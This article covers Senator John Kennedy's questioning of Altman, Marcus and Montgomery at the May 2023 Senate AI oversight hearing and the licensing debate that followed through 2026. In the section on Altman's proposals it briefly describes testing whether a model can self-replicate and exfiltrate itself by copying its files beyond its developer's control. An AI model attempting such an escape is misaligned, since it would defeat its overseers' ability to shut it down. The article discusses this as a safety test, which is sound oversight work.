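# Senator John Kennedy's questioning at the 2023 AI oversight hearing

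## Who is John Kennedy, and what was the May 2023 hearing?

John Neely Kennedy, a lawyer and former state treasurer, is a Republican senator from Louisiana. On 16 May 2023 he took part in a Senate hearing on artificial intelligence (AI). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, told senators that governments would have to intervene as AI models grew more powerful. Kennedy asked Altman and two other witnesses for two or three rules they would want Congress to adopt. He has since introduced his own AI bills.

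### Kennedy's career

Kennedy holds a bachelor's degree from Vanderbilt University (1973), a law degree from the University of Virginia (1977) and another law degree from Oxford (1979), according to the congressional biography in Voteview's *KENNEDY, John Neely (1951-)*. He was a partner in the Louisiana law firm Chaffe McCall and taught as an adjunct at Louisiana State University's law school from 2002 to 2016. His publications, according to the Office of Sen. John Kennedy's *Getting to know John Neely Kennedy*, include work on the Louisiana Products Liability Act, the state law on when a manufacturer must pay for harm its product causes. He drafted that law in 1988 as special counsel to Governor Buddy Roemer. A closely related question came up at the 2023 hearing, namely whether AI companies should pay for the harm their systems cause.

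From 1996 to 1999 he ran Louisiana's Department of Revenue, where he pushed for a taxpayers' bill of rights that promised people instructions in plain English. He also sat on the state's Gaming Control Board, which regulates casinos. Voters then elected him state treasurer five times, and he held that office from January 2000 until January 2017. As treasurer he managed the state's investments, oversaw state and local bond issues and returned unclaimed property to its owners.

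Kennedy was a Democrat when he first won the treasurer's office and when he lost a race for the US Senate in 2004. On 27 August 2007 he announced that he was becoming a Republican. He explained in an email to supporters that the public servants who had embraced his ideas were "primarily Republicans", according to Roll Call's *Louisiana Treasurer Sets Up Likely Battle With Landrieu* (2007). The email did not mention a Senate race, but CBS News' *Democrat Switches Parties In Louisiana, May Run Against Landrieu* reported that state party sources expected him to challenge the Democratic senator Mary Landrieu. He ran against her in 2008 and lost. He won a Senate seat on his third try, in 2016, and was re-elected in 2022. His term ends on 3 January 2029.

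In November 2022, six months before the AI hearing, the Office of Sen. John Kennedy listed him on five committees: Appropriations, Banking, Budget, Judiciary and Small Business. He now sits on the first four. He also chairs two subcommittees, one on energy and water spending and one on economic policy, according to John Kennedy for Senate's campaign page *A Little Bit About John Kennedy*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* lists him on four Judiciary subcommittees in the current Congress, including the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law, which held the 2023 hearing. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, now chairs that subcommittee.

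Kennedy will lose his chairmanships in January 2027. Democrats won control of the Senate in the November 2026 elections (CBS News, *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026), and the majority party holds the chairs. Kennedy will then be back in the minority, as he was in May 2023.

He has not declared himself a candidate for any other office. In late November 2026 he told Fox News that a presidential run in 2028 was "not likely" (Political Wire, *Kennedy Leaves Door Open to Possibility of 2028 Bid*, 2026). On 1 December he told the same network that he planned to seek re-election to the Senate, but said of a presidential run that he "would never rule it out" (Ornedo, *Republican Senator Floats White House Run at 76*, 2026).

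### How he questions witnesses

Outside Louisiana, Kennedy is probably best known for the way he talks. Political Wire's *John Kennedy Hits the Road With 2028 On His Mind* (2026) excerpts CNN's account of his campaigning for other Republicans in October 2026, which mentions "homespun quips" and "over-the-top insults". In hearings, he combines jokes with a courtroom habit of asking a short question that a layman can follow, waiting for the answer, and then asking a shorter one.

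In the best-known case, from December 2017, Kennedy questioned a nominee of his own party's president before the Judiciary Committee. President Trump had nominated Matthew Petersen, a member of the Federal Election Commission, for a federal judgeship in Washington. Kennedy asked whether Petersen had ever tried a jury trial, and he had not. Kennedy then asked, "Civil?", according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Judicial Nominee Withdraws After Bungling Confirmation Hearing* (2017). He also asked whether Petersen knew what a motion in limine was, a routine request to keep evidence out of a trial. Petersen replied that his background was not in litigation. MPR News' *Trump judicial nominee unable to answer basic questions of law* (2017) described the questioning as "five uncomfortable minutes". Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat on the committee, posted the video, it spread over the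 weekend, and Petersen withdrew on the Monday, as Gray (2017) reported in *Donald Trump's Judicial Nominee Withdraws After 'His Two Worst Minutes on Television'*.

Four months later, on 10 April 2018, Kennedy questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, at a joint session of two committees (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data*, 2018). Kennedy told him that he did not want to vote to regulate Facebook, "but by God I will", and that much depended on Zuckerberg. He then made headlines by telling him, "Your user agreement sucks." According to The Week's *Sen. John Kennedy 'gently' tells Mark Zuckerberg Facebook's 'user agreement sucks'*, Kennedy added that the agreement existed to protect the company and did nothing to inform users of their rights.

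These examples flatter Kennedy, since people remember the exchanges that went well for the questioner. Still, he used the joke in the Zuckerberg exchange to present himself as someone who would rather not regulate a technology company but might if it gave him cause.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, not quite six months before the hearing. The hearing's full title was "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Blumenthal opened by describing the session as "the first in a series of hearings intended to write the rules of AI", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senators gather testimony at a hearing,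 but any bill that follows must still pass both chambers of Congress to become law.

The subcommittee had six Democrats and five Republicans, including Kennedy. Nine of the eleven members attended, along with four other senators from the full Judiciary Committee, including its chair, Richard Durbin, and its senior Republican, Lindsey Graham.

Blumenthal began by playing a recording of what sounded like himself reading an opening statement, then revealed that voice-cloning software had produced the voice and ChatGPT had written the words. He said Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on social media and left children exposed to predators and toxic content. He wanted AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access, and pay when they caused harm. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said he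 did not know. Durbin acknowledged that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down, which is a drawback when dealing with a fast-moving technology.

Three witnesses testified.

Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, argued that the benefits of the tools his company had released "vastly outweigh the risks". He also said government intervention would be critical for more powerful future models, and suggested that the United States consider requiring licenses and tests for models above a certain capability level.

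Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and the chair of its AI ethics board, argued for "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than the technology itself. Her plan would require companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, to assess the system's effects on the public, including any bias.

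Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and founder of AI companies, argued that current systems were unreliable and that nobody could guarantee their safety. He also argued that the large companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, and thought the world might eventually need an international AI safety laboratory like CERN, the European physics center.

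The series continued on 25 July 2023, when the subcommittee heard from Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent AI researchers, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). In September it heard from a law professor and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Miller's *Transcript* (2023).

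### Oaths, turns and written questions

Before the three witnesses testified, Blumenthal swore them in, which he described as the Judiciary Committee's custom. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the inquiry risks prosecution for perjury. The oath therefore matters much more for answers about what a company has done than for forecasts or policy proposals, which made up much of the testimony.

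Each witness gave a short opening statement and submitted a longer written one. Senators then asked questions in seven-minute rounds. The seven minutes included both questions and answers, so a senator who put one question to all three witnesses had a little over two minutes for each, minus his own speaking time. With thirteen senators attending, a full round could take an hour and a half. A witness could use up most of a senator's turn with a long, gracious answer, which gave a questioner with Kennedy's habits a reason to demand a short one.

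A senator who has more questions than fit into seven minutes can send the rest to the witness in writing after the hearing. These are called questions for the record. The witness answers in writing, and the committee prints the questions and answers with the transcript. After the Facebook hearing, for instance, the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) asked a witness to return the questions and answers as a single document "for insertion in the printed hearing record". Written answers tend to be more exact and less spontaneous than spoken ones, since a company's lawyers have time to go over them.

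The table of contents in the Senate Judiciary Committee's volume lists written questions from Kennedy to Altman and Marcus, with their replies, and none to Montgomery. Blumenthal was the only other subcommittee member who sent any. The remaining questions came from Durbin and from Thom Tillis, a Republican on the full committee. The answers are hard to find because the volume, published in 2024, runs to more than 1,480 pages, over 1,200 of which reproduce a single report by an outside group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

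### What licensing a technology means

Altman suggested licensing, a measure much older than computers. A license requirement means that people need the government's permission to do something they could otherwise do freely, and the government can take that permission away. A casino operator, for example, has to satisfy a regulator before it opens and can later lose the right to stay open.

AI licensing would put developers in the same position. Lawmakers would choose a threshold, such as a level of capability or amount of computing power. A developer whose system crossed it would have to apply for permission to build or release the system and show that it met set standards. The developer could lose that permission by breaking the standards later. The rule would not affect a student training a small model at home. It would cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of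 their time, which in May 2023 included OpenAI's GPT-4.

Under liability, which Blumenthal favored in his opening statement, a company can release what it likes but must pay if someone gets hurt. This works tolerably well when a court can trace the harm and money can make up for it. Licensing appeals more to people who fear harms too large to repair afterwards. But it requires a regulator to judge a system in advance, knowing less than a court would know later, and gives the regulator the power to keep companies out of a market.

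Montgomery's approach, precision regulation, differs from licensing because it regulates uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Suppose a company uses one AI model both to draft marketing emails and to screen job applicants. Precision regulation would put strict duties on the screening and leave the emails mostly alone. A license based on capability would apply to the model itself, before anyone had decided how to use it.

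Any threshold based on capability needs a reliable way to measure capability, and Marcus explained during the first round of questions why that is difficult. If a model's training data contains the test questions, or similar ones, a high score is weak evidence of how the model will cope with anything new. Outsiders cannot check for this unless developers disclose their training data, and Marcus wanted them to be much more open about it. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its release, using outside experts as well as its own staff. A license would make such testing a legal duty, and someone other than the developer would decide whether the results were good enough.

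In his opening statement, he did not specify where the threshold should be or who should grant the license. Some senators in the room already liked the idea of a new federal AI agency. The law firm Pillsbury named Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the idea's supporters. All four attended the hearing but were not members of the subcommittee.

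## What did Kennedy ask, and what did the witnesses propose?

Kennedy spoke eighth, right after Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat. The senators before him had asked about elections, copyright, local news, lawsuits and military drones. Kennedy asked all three witnesses one question and spent most of his time trying to get a usable answer.

### Three hypotheses

Kennedy began by asking the witnesses to assume three things for the moment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. The first was that many members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence. The second was that this might not stop them from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and regulating the technology in a way that could hurt it. The third was that the AI community likely has a "berserk wing" that could, on purpose or by accident, use AI to kill everyone and "hurt us the entire time that we are dying".

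He then asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms or regulations, "if any", that they would introduce as "queen or king for a day".

Kennedy never asserted that AI researchers might wipe out humanity, although the third hypothesis can sound that way out of context. He asked the witnesses to assume it and say what would follow, much as trial lawyers often do with expert witnesses. The first hypothesis was not especially provocative at the hearing, because Durbin, the committee's Democratic chair, had already said he was not sure Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise.

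If Congress is likely to regulate badly, as the second hypothesis holds, it should probably do less, but if someone might use AI to kill everyone, as the third holds, it should do a good deal. Kennedy was asking for rules strong enough to address the third problem and simple enough that a poorly informed Congress would not wreck them. By including the words "if any", he left room for a witness to say that no such rules existed, but none of the three did.

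### Montgomery and "transparency"

Montgomery answered first and returned to transparency and explainability (being able to account for why a system produced a particular result). Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency. She said companies should disclose the data they train AI on and how the model performs, and should maintain continuous governance. "Governance by whom?" he asked. She mentioned technology governance, organizational governance and rules. "Which rules?" he asked, then told the whole panel, "this is your chance, folks, to tell us how to get this right".

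Montgomery then returned to precision regulation, and Kennedy asked for an example. She pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, which would ban some uses as too dangerous. Kennedy asked whether she meant that Congress should first pass a law specifying what people can and cannot use AI for. Montgomery replied that Congress needed to define the highest-risk uses. When he asked if there was anything else, she added impact assessments, a requirement that companies show their work, and protection for training data.

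After six follow-up questions, the proposal resembled the outline of a law. Congress would ban a few uses and require impact assessments for others. An assessment of a hiring tool might involve checking whether it turned away qualified applicants from one group more often than from another.

Montgomery did not give Kennedy an example of a high-risk use. She could have cited algorithms used in elections, since she had just told Coons that these should all come with disclosures about their data and performance. Her difficulty came partly from precision regulation itself, which specifies little until someone lists the high-risk uses.

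### Marcus's drug-approval model

Kennedy gave Marcus blunter instructions, including "please don't just use concepts". Marcus responded with a numbered list.

Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines. A drugmaker has to show the FDA evidence from trials before it can sell a new drug. If a company wanted to release an AI system to 100 million people, Marcus said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it".

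Marcus explained his proposal in more detail to other senators. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat who spoke after Kennedy, that a developer should have to make a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the benefits of its system outweigh the harms. Scientists from outside the company would then judge whether the developer had addressed enough of the risks. Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, a program that outside developers had built within weeks of OpenAI's releasing plugins for ChatGPT. Auto-GPT gave AI systems access to source code and the internet, which frightened him, and he wanted an external agency to demand reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product. Later in the hearing, he suggested that companies could still release systems to a million or even ten million people, to find problems before reaching 100 million or a billion.

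Kennedy liked how concrete this was. "I'm not sure I agree with it, but that's a good one," he said. Marcus replied, "You didn't ask for three that you would agree with." Kennedy moved on to the next item without explaining his doubt.

Marcus proposed a "nimble" monitoring agency that would follow AI systems both before and after release and have the authority to recall them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can easily recall it by switching it off. A recall is much harder when the developer has published the model's files and thousands of people have downloaded them, and Marcus did not discuss that case.

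His third proposal was to fund short-term and long-term research on AI safety. He wanted work on AI that could reason about what it was doing, and on AI "constitutions", written principles that guide a model's behavior. He thought current technology was poor at behaving ethically and honestly. Kennedy cut him off while he was arguing that funders should pay for more trustworthy models instead of just bigger ones. Kennedy's second hypothesis applied less to this than to any of the witnesses' other proposals to him, because a research grant doesn't restrict anyone.

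### Altman's agency, tests and audits

"Here's your shot," Kennedy told Altman, who also had three proposals.

The first was a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could revoke a license and would make sure developers complied with safety standards.

The second was the standards themselves, which Altman wanted to focus on dangerous capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something seriously harmful. A model would have to pass specific tests before its developer could deploy it. His example, which he said OpenAI had used in the past, was checking whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". To exfiltrate itself, a model would have to copy its own files out of the developer's computers and get the copy running somewhere the developer could not switch it off. Testers can give a model tools and a goal in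 a controlled setting and see how many of the necessary steps it completes. Altman offered to send Kennedy's office a long list of other tests.

His third proposal was independent audits. Experts who worked for neither the company nor the agency would check whether a model met the agency's stated thresholds, including "percentages of performance on question X or Y". The audits would guard against a developer that grades its own model too leniently and a regulator that lacks the expertise to notice.

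Altman was the only witness who tied his answer to one of Kennedy's hypotheses, the third. The match was imperfect, because Kennedy had described people using AI to kill, whereas a model that copies itself to other computers is dangerous even if nobody intends harm. Altman gave a closer match later, when Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which capabilities should bring a model under the law. He named the ability to help create novel biological agents and to persuade or manipulate people.

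Ossoff also asked Altman where the threshold for requiring a license might be set. Altman said the easiest method would be to require one for any model built with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount would have to change over time, for instance falling as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to define. Models below the threshold would face lighter regulation, so that start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers could continue their work.

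Altman told Hirono that licensing was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and not for what models could do in May 2023. He said getting there might take a long time. By that account, OpenAI's GPT-4 would probably not have needed a license.

Altman and Marcus both wanted someone to check AI systems before release, but Marcus would base the requirement on the number of users and Altman on the power of the model. A mediocre chatbot with 100 million users would face Marcus's review but might never need Altman's license. A very capable model with a few hundred customers could need the license without facing the review.

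### Graham got there first

Altman suggested licensing in his opening statement, and Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican, got him to commit to the idea two turns before Kennedy spoke. People who know the hearing from clips may wrongly credit Kennedy with drawing out the proposal.

Graham compared AI with nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission governs how companies build nuclear plants, and they need a license from it to build one. He asked whether Altman agreed that the tools OpenAI was creating should need a license too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. Graham then proposed an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create". Altman said he would be enthusiastic about that, and Marcus said "Absolutely". Graham added that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its license, and Altman said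 that power should clearly be part of the agency's job.

Montgomery disagreed and wanted to build on existing regulators. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for the technology, she said, "I don't think so." On licenses, she conceded "some of them, potentially, yes." Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could oppose an agency for what might be the most transformative technology ever. She later softened her position, answering "Oh, absolutely" when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked if she could at least imagine the need for a nimble monitoring agency.

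Altman's support for licensing was already known when Kennedy questioned him. By refusing to accept general principles, Kennedy got him to propose the license, the tests and the audits in a single answer of about a minute, which is probably why the answer is easy to quote. Altman has since moved away from part of that proposal. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject government approvals before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department.

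### "I love my current job"

After Altman listed his proposals, Kennedy asked him, "Would you be qualified, if we promulgated those rules, to administer those rules?" Altman said, "I love my current job," and people in the room laughed. Kennedy then asked whether anyone else would be qualified. Altman said OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations.

Press accounts treated this as close to a job offer. Fox News (2023) opened its report by saying Altman was not interested in becoming the government's top AI regulator, and in a photo caption described Kennedy as pressing him on whether he would want to administer the rules. TechCrunch described Kennedy as "so charmed" by Altman.

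Kennedy asked only whether Altman was qualified, but Altman replied as if he had been asked whether he was available. Reporters who described an offer were following Altman's lead, and Fox News printed the question in full. Kennedy may have been entertaining the idea of an offer. He may equally have been testing whether anyone outside the AI companies could do the work, as his follow-up suggests. When he asked a judicial nominee about his qualifications in 2017, he did not mean to flatter him.

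Altman never said whether he was qualified. He also offered to suggest people who might run the new agency, even though it would regulate his company, and Kennedy did not comment on this.

### Altman's pay and shares

Kennedy then asked Altman, "You make a lot of money, do you?" Altman said no and added, "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Equity is an ownership share in a company, and it is how most technology founders get rich. Kennedy asked, "Really?" and told Altman, "You need a lawyer or an agent." Altman said he was doing the job because he loved it.

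This mattered to the rest of his testimony, which he gave under oath. When a chief executive asks for regulation, people may suspect that he wants rules his smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. He has less to gain from such rules if he owns no shares.

Later reporting largely supports Altman's statement. Burleigh (2025), in *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company*, reported that he held no equity and earned $76,001 a year, which is more than health insurance costs but very little for the head of a company that size. He was nonetheless worth $1.9 billion, thanks to early investments in companies such as Uber, Airbnb and Reddit. His answer to Kennedy was about his pay at OpenAI, and a listener could easily have concluded that he was not wealthy.

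Altman himself has also qualified the claim that he has no equity in OpenAI. In a December 2024 interview, he said he had a very small indirect stake through an old fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run.

Altman's lack of equity has become stranger as OpenAI has grown. In February 2026 he still had none, while the company's roughly 4,000 employees were receiving an average of $1.5 million each in stock, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. By June, OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public, and Fortune (2026) put its value at $852 billion. In October, Altman was still explaining his lack of equity to Vanity Fair, telling the magazine that if the share price drops, "then it falls", according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*.

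### The answers in writing

Kennedy asked Altman to send him the information about tests, and Altman agreed. Kennedy then sent written questions to Altman and Marcus.

Marcus replied on 13 June 2023 in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023). The document omits the questions and the senators' names, but the printed hearing record places his answers to Kennedy last, so the final set of three was almost certainly for Kennedy. In the first answer, he expanded his three proposals to eight. The additions included a global AI agency, far more openness about training data, and "licensing and watermarking" of AI systems. A watermark is a hidden signal in a system's output that shows where it came from. Marcus wanted licenses and watermarks so that people could trace who was liable for harm, whereas Altman wanted a license to control who could build or release a powerful model.

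In his second answer, Marcus said the outside experts in his proposed safety review could ask for more data or further safeguards, while small research releases would need little more than registration. He thought similar issues would come up with driverless cars and large fleets of robots.

In the third answer, the witness sketched an agency, though he admitted he was no expert on how to structure one. He would start from the FDA's organization chart, with a commissioner at the top. Each director under the commissioner would handle a type of AI, such as driverless cars, or a type of risk, such as cybercrime or market manipulation. Judging by this answer, Kennedy wanted to know what the agency would look like in practice, though he had not said he favored creating one.

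In *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), Kennedy first asked which factors were most important for Congress to consider when regulating AI. In his reply, dated 22 June, Altman noted that many existing laws already applied and said companies could make voluntary commitments in the meantime. He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and compared them with the licenses governments require in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. License holders might have to adopt strong security and assess risks before release. He conceded that nobody had settled how to define these models or how to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily.

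This was more cautious than what he had told Kennedy in May. Licensing survived, but nowhere in his answers to Kennedy did he mention a new agency or independent audits. It was not written especially for Kennedy either, since Altman sent Durbin the same text in reply to a question about guardrails. (Marcus also gave Durbin the same list of eight.)

In his second question, Kennedy asked for a list of the dangerous capability evaluations that OpenAI used. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, which describes the risks OpenAI looked for in GPT-4, what it found and what it did about them. He cited page 4 for a short list of safety challenges, pages 4 to 20 for the evaluations and pages 21 to 25 for the countermeasures. That is a reasonable answer, though it left Kennedy's staff to extract the list themselves. Altman added that OpenAI and other leading laboratories were still working on standardized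 tests.

In his third question, Kennedy asked for "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before deployment, which is almost exactly what Altman had said he would require by law. Altman instead sent a description of OpenAI's review process. OpenAI tested completely new models extensively, but put small changes to existing models through only some of that testing. An internal safety board also reviewed models likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities.

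Altman wrote that OpenAI "sometimes" set numerical targets, such as the percentage of outputs in a risk category that a model should refuse. At other times it relied on broader judgments, such as whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a point it believed was safe enough. An outside auditor could check a refusal rate against a target, but it is hard to see how one could check whether a company's understanding had converged. Altman did not tell Kennedy which tests, if any, a model had to pass every time.

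## How were the licensing proposals received, and what became of them?

### Doubts in the hearing room

Several senators liked the idea of a licensing agency, but others had doubts, as did Montgomery. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, she told Coons that existing regulators had said they could already police AI in their own fields, and that she did not want to slow down rules for present risks. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, which weakened her case because only Congress could give them those powers.

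Mazie Hirono, who spoke right after Kennedy, said she could not "envision or imagine" a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman first suggested labels on AI-generated images, and she pointed out that labels don't require a licensing scheme. He then limited his licensing proposal to future systems, and she agreed that artificial general intelligence could do major harm. She also doubted Montgomery's alternative of regulating uses, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she did not see how regulators would separate the two.

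Hawley distrusted agencies in general. He said they "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been happening for a hundred years. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, perhaps because the industry employs most of the experts. Hawley instead wanted Congress to give anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to sue the company.

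Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue. Marcus said that relying on lawsuits would make a lot of lawyers wealthy, that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law had gaps, such as for mass-produced misinformation. When Hawley asked if he really thought the courts were slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways he did. Hawley's better point was that the threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behavior long before any verdict. That threat might help with bad medical advice, but much less with the kind of catastrophe Kennedy had asked about.

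Marcus was also concerned about regulatory capture. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus said the rules might do nothing except keep out small companies that could not afford to comply. Altman worried about slowing American companies while China moved ahead. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

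### The case against licensing, and the replies

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed Altman's call for licensing, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, also told the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for government approval of AI.

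Critics most often complained that licensing would protect the leading companies. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, compared it to nuclear non-proliferation and argued that only incumbents would benefit. To get a license, a company has to pay for lawyers, testers and delays, and OpenAI can spread that expense over far more users than a start-up can. They also thought that concentrating AI in a few companies would make it less safe.

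Altman answered that the threshold would put the burden on OpenAI, Google and a few others. This is a decent answer, but a start-up that caught up with OpenAI would need a license just as it became a serious competitor. Altman also came close to conceding the critics' point when he told Booker that having few companies at the leading edge had dangers but also benefits, because there would be fewer to watch.

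Open models, whose files anyone can download, are a harder case, because revoking a license does not recall copies already downloaded. Above the threshold, a regulator would probably have to forbid open release or accept that revocation would not work. The exemption for smaller models avoids this problem as long as open models stay well behind the best ones, but they may not. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), predicts that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. He wants federal rules that do not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argues that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, but this will be less reassuring once one of them reaches the frontier.

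Critics objected to the threshold itself for different reasons. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief, warned that it is not obvious how to turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule, and that doing so may not be technically feasible in some cases. It also warned that a new AI super-regulator's duties could overlap or conflict with those of existing agencies. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), found that drug-style approval, applied simplistically, would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can update a model every few weeks and customers can attach new tools to it. Brookings instead thought the threshold would leave too much out, and called licensing especially insufficient if it covered only the most capable models.

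Anderljung and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They conceded that licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive. They also distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. Licensing in other risky industries mostly resembles a deployment license, but someone could steal a dangerous model before its release, so they suggested that adding a development license might be useful.

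Kapoor and Narayanan argued that enforcing a licensing rule was not feasible, because developers can train models in many countries and any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time. Altman had given Durbin a partial answer at the hearing, saying that the most powerful models need large numbers of advanced chips, that the supply of those chips is limited, and that the United States has power over the companies involved. This argument is plausible for the largest training runs, but much less so for a model that was at the frontier two years ago and that many more people can now afford to reproduce.

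The complaint that licensing would protect incumbents such as OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that it could not be enforced, because a rule that nobody can enforce should not protect them much. Both complaints could still be partly true if honest start-ups obeyed the rule and everyone else ignored it.

Lawyers identified other problems. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs, though not enough to rule out regulation. An agency would also have to stay within the authority Congress gave it. Due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because officials cannot take that interest away without a fair procedure.

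The critics were probably right about the models of 2023, and by their own accounts Altman and Anderljung's group largely agreed. The two sides disagreed about what to prepare for later. Stanford HAI favored mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and third-party audits under government oversight. That would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without hiring many experts. American policy has since moved roughly in this direction, although most federal measures are still voluntary.

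### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law, the "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act". It proposed a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, although Hawley had warned four months earlier that agencies get captured by the interests they regulate. Licensed developers would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a license, according to *Certified Safe*.

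In return, Hawley got an outline that included a right for private citizens to sue AI companies, which he had proposed at the hearing, and conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff to reduce the risk of regulatory capture.

The outline was also stricter than Altman's plan. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would have to register, while his plan would probably not have covered it. The outline otherwise contained some version of all three ideas he had given Kennedy.

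Congress never passed it. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to join a federal testing program before deployment. That bill has not passed either.

### How Altman's position changed

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing about winning the AI race. He told the senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. He still accepted federal rules but wanted a single light-touch framework that would let companies move quickly.

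A year later he was making much the same case in private meetings. In June 2026 he sought the testing money from lawmakers and wanted the Commerce Department to have more scientists, including experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons, Stanciuc reported, citing people familiar with his message. President Trump had just signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of government testing before full release.

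That same week OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). It proposed basing federal rules on state laws from California, New York and Illinois, and making CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing, the main federal institution for frontier safety. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists its contents, including evaluations of severe risks, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety.

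By September OpenAI was asking for more, with Lehane calling for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" that would apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also wanted governments to agree on safety bars that would determine when development should slow or stop. He did not mention a license, but a safety bar that a company had to meet before continuing would work much like one. Lehane did not explain who would decide whether the company had met it.

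Some coverage made this request sound closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than it was. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company wanted Congress to require alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, before deployment. Lehane's text mentions such a requirement only as one OpenAI had set for itself, to evaluate its Astra model before using it more widely inside the company.

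In mid-September of that year, Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, according to *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* (Constantin, 2026). *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in October he said the world should accept some harm from AI for the sake of its benefits, but not "catastrophic risks". He added that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic still differed on regulation, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026).

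In both 2023 and 2026, Altman and his company wanted demanding rules for the most capable models and few for everyone else. But he no longer wants the government to be able to refuse permission in advance.

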